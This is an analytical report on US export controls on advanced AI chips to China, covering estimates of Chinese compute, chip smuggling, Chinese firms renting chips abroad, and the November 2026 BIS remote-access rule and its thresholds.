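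Chinese industry measures computing power in exaflops, each a billion billion operations per second. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 88% in a year. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the projection counts 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it counts 8-bit ones, so it doesn't suggest that the American estimates are too low.

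Satellite images provide some evidence of what China has built. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch measured the rooftop cooling equipment and used the amount of heat it could remove to infer the electrical power. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. In November 2026, Epoch put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and Colossus 2 will grow as well.

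Comparing single sites is a crude way to compare two countries, since China could spread its chips over more places, but it suggests that electricity isn't what holds China back. Huawei can find the land and power at Horinger, but it runs the site mostly on its Ascend 910C, a chip rated at about three-quarters of an H100. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so even that chip isn't wholly Chinese.

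Huawei also trails Nvidia in total output. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, a chip from 2022.

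Chinese developers have made more progress in running models on Huawei's chips than in training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. It then optimized its V4 model of April 2026 for Ascend, and Huawei's systems could run it from the first day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In September DeepSeek announced that it was replacing Nvidia chips with Ascend in its infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026). Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for training. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers.

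The controls have greatly reduced the number of chips China has, but they have had a much smaller effect on how good its best models are. The Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the American ones. It says the gap is this small largely because of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. The controls may do more to limit how many people and companies China can serve with those models, since every user takes up chip time.

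### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Epoch then estimated sales inside China, where trading in these chips is legal, by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000.

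The approach based on allegations depends heavily on two cases. About half of the alleged total comes from a US indictment over $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro, and most of the rest comes from suspicions about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and chose 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

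Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the think tank's number and Epoch used the think tank's method for counting dealers.

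Customs records are better corroboration of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Buyers have also used false names to get around the controls on design tools. In July 2025 the US software company Cadence admitted selling chip-design tools to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015. Cadence paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

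Still, smuggling has fallen well short of demand. Dealers can charge prices that buyers wouldn't pay if they had an easy alternative. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The main objection to the chip controls is that they protect Huawei from competition in China. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia have to buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve. Sales figures fit this argument well. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero.

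Factory capacity is growing too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates the capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

A processor die is no use for AI without memory, though, and memory is what Huawei lacks. Epoch's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

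| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is projected to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch calculates that Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's total could be higher, because the calculation leaves out chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM and already make up half of Huawei's units.

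The equipment controls also limit the processors China can make. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

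The objection also assumes that Beijing would have let Nvidia keep the market. The Institute for Progress argues that China would steer buyers to domestic chips whatever Washington did, so American sales would add to China's compute without slowing Huawei. Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong supports this. It has kept most of them out, though they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output and Chinese companies are paying triple for servers on the gray market. American controls did not create Beijing's preference for domestic chips, though four years of them may well have strengthened it.

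Supporters of the controls sometimes overstate their case. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that Huawei's output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if it rose a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch's count, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is shipping this year. The Council more plausibly warns that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

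The objection is strongest on software. Software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and developers avoid those chips when they can get Nvidia's. A shortage of Nvidia chips forces developers to find the faults and report them to Huawei, and equipment controls can't undo what is learned that way. DeepSeek went from a failed training run to a model tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it would have had much less reason to make that effort if Nvidia chips had been freely on sale.

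How much China's self-sufficiency matters depends on whether the United States wants to stay ahead or to keep China below a fixed level of compute. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026.

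## How Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries

Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips at home can rent them abroad, where the hardware costs far less. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 on the international market sold for $2.8 million in China in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. An operator in Malaysia or Japan pays the international price, so it can offer a Shanghai tenant computing power that would cost several times as much to set up in China.

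### One rental from start to finish

The clearest example is INF Tech's rental of chips in Indonesia, because the Wall Street Journal traced the chips from California. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. The Chinese company Inspur, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent, but Aivres is American and could still buy from Nvidia. PC Gamer reports that Aivres sold 32 server racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat owns and runs the machines, and INF Tech pays to use them.

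Fudzilla reported that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. If so, the chips went to Indonesia because a Chinese company wanted them, a point that later became important to the legal argument.

Once a rental like this begins, the operator gives the tenant accounts on the machines, and the tenant's engineers work on them remotely over an encrypted connection. Fifteen trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 13 hours. During training, the engineers periodically save a copy of the model's weights in case a machine fails. The same line can send a finished model with a trillion weights, about one terabyte, to China in under 15 minutes.

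### Why rentals seemed lawful before November 2026

Tom's Hardware notes that lawyers told the Journal INF Tech's arrangement was legal, which was consistent with BIS's longstanding advice on computing services. Nvidia took the same view of foreign cloud companies in general. In Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, a spokesperson says that the rules "by design" allow approved firms to build and operate clouds outside controlled countries.

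The headquarters test of October 2023 covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" based in China. The rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that merely rented it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Most of the industry assumed it wasn't. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have limited such rentals.

When BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, it said the 2023 wording had already covered some rentals. On this reading, the exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. INF Tech's rental may therefore have needed a licence, depending on whether Indosat's 32 racks count as a data center of their own.

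This reading is hard to accept because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls. BIS apparently thought it needed the new law. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

Tan reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for 15,000 B200 chips from Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The Financial Times is more cautious. In the passage that Wccftech quotes, it says that one large customer gets "a significant portion" of the chips, and that people familiar with the matter identify that customer as Tencent. The chips are for data centers in Osaka and Sydney.

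Datasection has not named the customer. Nearly all its revenue from AI infrastructure, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, came through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. A chip seller that checked both its direct customer and that company's customer would have found only Japanese companies.

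Tencent also arranged a much bigger lease with the American cloud company Oracle, for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia over five years. Oracle cancelled it in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. The remote-access rule did not yet exist, so Oracle probably complied because it had a lot to lose by angering the US government.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train parts of their leading models in Singapore and Malaysia. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that they rent chips in data centers with non-Chinese owners. The newspaper's sources say that the move sped up from April 2025, when the United States began requiring licenses for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. If they are right, a control on selling chips pushed Chinese companies towards renting better ones. DeepSeek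 was an exception and trained in China, because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans.

Neither company publishes how many chips it rents. The best clue about ByteDance comes from Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there that probably have Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a "leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, which is probably right. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips, since a data center may charge for space and power as well as computing.

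Smaller developers also rent chips abroad. The White House has said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used Blackwell chips in Thailand. Moonshot later held talks with European cloud companies about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells to serve its models to users.

The Financial Times reports that Nvidia began to limit these rentals itself in 2026, when its sales teams verbally told cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under any new contracts. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. One operator in Singapore complained that it was hard to find that many non-Chinese customers outside the United States, which suggests that much of the region's business comes from China.

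### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rented chips to Alibaba and is under criminal investigation on suspicion of sending chips to China. It split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia approved it as a cloud partner that November.

In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit. Alibaba paid in June, and that month Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also lent money through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.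 Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that it had imported by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

Some of this hardware allegedly went on to China. Bloomberg compared trade records with what Nvidia had told the US government it saw in Megaspeed's data centers, and found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia reported seeing. Nvidia then checked separate warehouses and said it had found boards of the type with the biggest discrepancy, but wouldn't say how many, so the missing chips could be in storage. Bloomberg also found, from filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and its former head, Alice Huang, installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a data center in Shanghai. That is harder to explain innocently. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

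In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that it did so after a visit during which Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to look at some boxes. In October 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and didn't mention the list. In November 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 more Blackwell chips, shipped by an Nvidia assembly partner. Nvidia's general counsel has indicated that Nvidia may not have told such partners about its ban on sales to Megaspeed.

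According to the congressman Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang now accepts that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China, which he had previously denied (Novostimira's *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю*). That admission doesn't show that Megaspeed diverted them.

Three countries are still investigating:

- **United States.** The Commerce Department began an inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. It has brought no charges. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and other linked companies on the Entity List, as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. A listing requires only a judgment about risk, so it doesn't establish that Megaspeed broke the law. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted chips and that it will contest the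 decision.
- **Singapore.** Police have been looking into possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. They found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang on that point, but warned her for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Singapore has also charged Li Ming, an associate of hers, with making false statements to the server maker Supermicro. The Wall Street Journal reports that he helped run Megaspeed, but the charges don't name the company (Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*).
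- **Malaysia.** The government said in November 2026 that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips brought into the country, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. It has not announced any findings.

Until November 2026, renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba seemed lawful, while sending the same chips to Shanghai was a crime. Both begin with the same purchase by the same kind of company, so an investigator can't tell from sales records alone which one took place.

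### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

The Institute for Progress estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in 2026 is in other countries, and ChinaTalk estimates about the same share for November 2026. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents in clusters suited to training the most advanced models, a third of China's compute for that purpose. Rented chips make up a larger share of this compute because they tend to be newer and in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

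In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that rentals made up more than a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk built a new model between the two estimates, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies gave up rentals. Its April estimate of China's total compute was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and it named remote access as one of the two biggest sources of uncertainty.

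A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. This match gives only limited support to the figure because it depends on an assumption about what share of China's chips are in use at any moment. The analyst calculated that the work requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided that by an assumed share of 20%. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

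The estimates of rented compute also depend heavily on who the tenants are at a few sites. Epoch AI tracks large data centers worldwide. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute it finds at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam holds most of the rest. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The tenants there are "likely Chinese", but if one of the big sites served someone else, the total would fall sharply.

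ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, almost a third of the country's total compute. The institute was urging Washington to restrict rentals when it made that projection, so the figure is best read as what China would have rented without the November rule.

### What a rented cluster can train

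A rough calculation can test Tan's claim that INF Tech's chips are far too few to train a new leading model:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

A B200's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is its TPP of about 36,000 divided by 16 bits, or about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful work, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 models, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.

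- Datasection's 15,000 chips: 15,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations
- INF Tech's 2,300 chips: 2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

These can be compared with real training runs. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

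| Training run or rental | Operations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **INF Tech's cluster for 90 days** | **1.6 × 10²⁵** |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| **Datasection's chips for 90 days** | **1.0 × 10²⁶** |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Tan's claim holds for the largest American training runs, but not for the Chinese models that caused the alarm of January 2025. INF Tech's cluster would need about 30 times as long, or more than seven years, to match Grok 4's training run, and the biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the cluster could do the computing for V3's training run in about 18 days.

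Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failed attempts before the final training run, so 18 days of chip time wouldn't have been enough to create V3 from scratch. There is no sign that INF Tech, whose systems are for finance and science, tried to build a general model like V3.

The Datasection figure is an upper bound, since Tencent may have only part of the 15,000 chips. The chips are in two cities about 8,000 kilometers apart, too far for an ordinary training run to use both sites. Even half of the chips could do more computation in 90 days than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. If Oracle's 100,000 chips had been B200s, they could have done 7 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time, more than it took to train Grok 4.

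A single rental can supply a significant share of the computing power China needs for AI training, and a company can hold several rentals at once. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis estimated that all of China's AI training needed a cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents. If one B200 equals 2.5 H100s, the Datasection chips alone would provide 29% of that.

There are early signs that losing access to rented chips is slowing Chinese developers. Since the November rule, Zhipu has reportedly delayed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centers in Asia have spare capacity (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). After only a few weeks, it is too early to tell whether the delays will last.

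### Rentals inside the United States

Nobody has published reliable data on how much compute Chinese companies rent in the United States, which companies rent it, or what they use it for. Tan thinks such rentals are probably taking place. He suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States, but this is a guess about their motives and doesn't show what they actually do.

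In Johor, researchers can look for large new data centers and work out who the main tenant is. This method wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting 2,000 chips from a big American cloud provider, because the company would be one customer among thousands and the building would look the same from outside. The only remaining evidence would be the provider's customer records, which are not public.

The gap in the data matters more now because the November rule doesn't appear to cover data centers on US soil. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers might start renting chips in Virginia in large numbers. Outsiders would struggle to notice the increase without a figure for how much they rented there before.

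## How the United States restricts rented computing power

BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a customer abroad use software on an American server was not an export if the customer couldn't download the software and received no code or licence key.

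Congress could close the resulting gap in the chip controls by giving BIS the authority to control remote access. Without such a law, officials have tried basing rules on the customer's identity, the finished model and, since November 2026, the chip again.

### From customer checks to a stalled bill

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department relied on emergency economic powers instead of export law, so the rules would have applied whether or not a rental counted as an export. The government would have learned who was renting chips, including chips in data centers inside the United States, but cloud companies would not have needed a licence to rent them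 to a Chinese company. The department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty.

A week earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could receive chips under an exception. BIS would by default refuse applications for countries under an arms embargo. The rule capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without the chips counting towards their country's cap.

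Large American cloud companies could obtain a single authorization to build data centers in many countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These limits would have affected Chinese tenants indirectly, because capping the number of chips in Malaysia, for example, also limits how much computing power anyone can rent there.

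BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* responded more directly to the 2009 advice by adding the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled items. BIS claimed jurisdiction over these weights worldwide, so sending a finished model from Malaysia to Shanghai could have needed a licence even if renting the chips did not.

The weights control applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would have limited its effect. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that, and INF Tech's Indonesian cluster would need about a year and a half to perform that many operations. DeepSeek's models would have been exempt anyway, since the company publishes their weights.

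Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and published guidance on rented computing power, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes. The guidance treated supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers as a "red flag", a warning sign that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List.

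The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to cover remote access by foreign adversaries. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Senate had not passed it by December 3, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad for companies that rent chips abroad. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

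### How the November rule connects a rental to an export

BIS released the remote-access rule on November 15, 2026, before the Senate had acted, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The rule also uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, as an executive order from Trump requires.

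The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates the chip and still treats the rental as a use of the chip rather than an export. Under new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

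The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip moving.

The section covers chips under code 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, as well as computers containing those chips and related software and technology. AnJie Broad lists Nvidia's A100, A800, H100, H200, H800, B200 and B300 and AMD's MI300X and MI325X among the covered products. The A100 dates from 2020, so an operator can't avoid the rule by offering Chinese tenants its older machines. Nor can it avoid the rule by putting the chips into foreign-made servers, because BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

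No licence exceptions are available, but BIS reviews each application case by case. This makes the rule more lenient towards renting than towards buying. For example, BIS applies a presumption of denial when a supplier seeks a licence to sell B200s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not when the buyer is a Malaysian company that plans to rent the chips to that subsidiary.

### What a seller has to know

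A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of that use, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data center's checks on its customers and to be able to produce them. If the data center refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

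A chip seller must therefore find out about its customer's customers. It may also have to look beyond them, because BIS counts indirect access. If a Korean company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model on them for a company in Shanghai, the data center is providing compute "for" the Shanghai company. Holland & Knight quotes a passage in which BIS also applies this to a tenant that provides models to Chinese companies. Read literally, that could include a Korean company that trains a chatbot for its own purposes and then sells access to a bank in Beijing. BIS may not have meant to go that far, since a data center would have difficulty knowing who uses every tenant's finished product.

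Lawyers disagree about which companies count as Chinese. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the data center's checks must also cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people located in China. National Law Review explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. AnJie Broad treats the two tests as separate, so a Chinese founder or minority shareholder would not by itself make a company Chinese. Holland & Knight suspects that BIS wants control to help determine who the ultimate parent is. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the licence requirement as covering any company that Chinese individuals own or control. If a Singapore start-up's founder lives in Shanghai,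 a data center could rent to it without a licence on AnJie Broad's reading but might need one on Jones Day's.

Whoever ships the chips must also warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted rentals will need authorization. BIS can require a licence for specified shipments, regardless of what a company knows, by notifying the company in writing.

### The threshold in chips and in training time

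Twelve million TPP is a small cluster by the standards of 2026. National Law Review converted it into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

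INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Datasection's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but a cluster of 758 H100s draws only about 1 megawatt.

Because TPP adjusts for bit length, a cluster at the threshold has the same training speed whichever of these chips the operator uses:

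- 12,000,000 ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second at peak
- at 40% utilisation: 3.0 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second

Dividing the size of some known training runs by this speed gives the time that a cluster at the threshold would need:

| Training run | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 127 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
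| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

DeepSeek's own account provides a check on the first figure. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same processing speed as the H100. That would take 153 days on 758 chips, a little longer than the calculated time.

A Chinese company that stays below the threshold could therefore repeat the V3 training run in four or five months, but it could not train a leading 2026 model on that cluster. It could still adapt existing models and run small experiments.

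It could also serve a model to customers. If each copy of a trillion-weight model runs on two eight-chip H100 servers, the 94 servers that stay just under the threshold could run 47 copies.

The limit applies to each data center, though, not to a tenant's total. To stop operators from labeling one cluster as two, BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which are sites that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". According to AnJie Broad, common ownership alone doesn't link them. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at each one.

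Such scattered chips would be of little use for one large training run but would work well for serving a model, since each copy of the model answers its own requests. The rule may therefore leave a gap for the work that is easiest to divide. BIS could answer that software that spreads users' requests over all ten sites makes them one unit. That reading is reasonable because the definition includes digital as well as physical links, but the ten operators might not know of each other.

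### Chips that are already abroad

An ordinary export control applies when goods are shipped. BIS has made its chip controls apply after shipment as well, by defining a change from a permitted to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. For example, a Malaysian data center that serves local banks needs a licence to take on a large Chinese tenant, because this counts as transferring its chips to a new use even if they stay in place. Whoever owns or operates the machines must get the licence, even if that company had no part in importing them. The rule also applies to American-owned data centers abroad.

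BIS says data centers that provided a "significant" volume of compute to Chinese companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that a pending application is not enough.

BIS does not define "significant" in this provision. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means the same 12 million TPP as elsewhere. The consequences for an operator that continues service without a licence are also unclear. The phrase about future restrictions suggests the operator might only lose access to new chips, but AnJie Broad warns that BIS could treat continued service as an unauthorized change of use and impose fines as well.

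The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a sale of about $100 million, like the one behind INF Tech's rental, the maximum would be about $200 million. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers this work less of a threat to national security and has therefore exempted it. The exemption covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content and do nothing else. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

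The supplier must send BIS the names of the Chinese companies, the TPP they receive, and evidence that they use it only for recommendations. BIS has posted instructions for these reports on its website.

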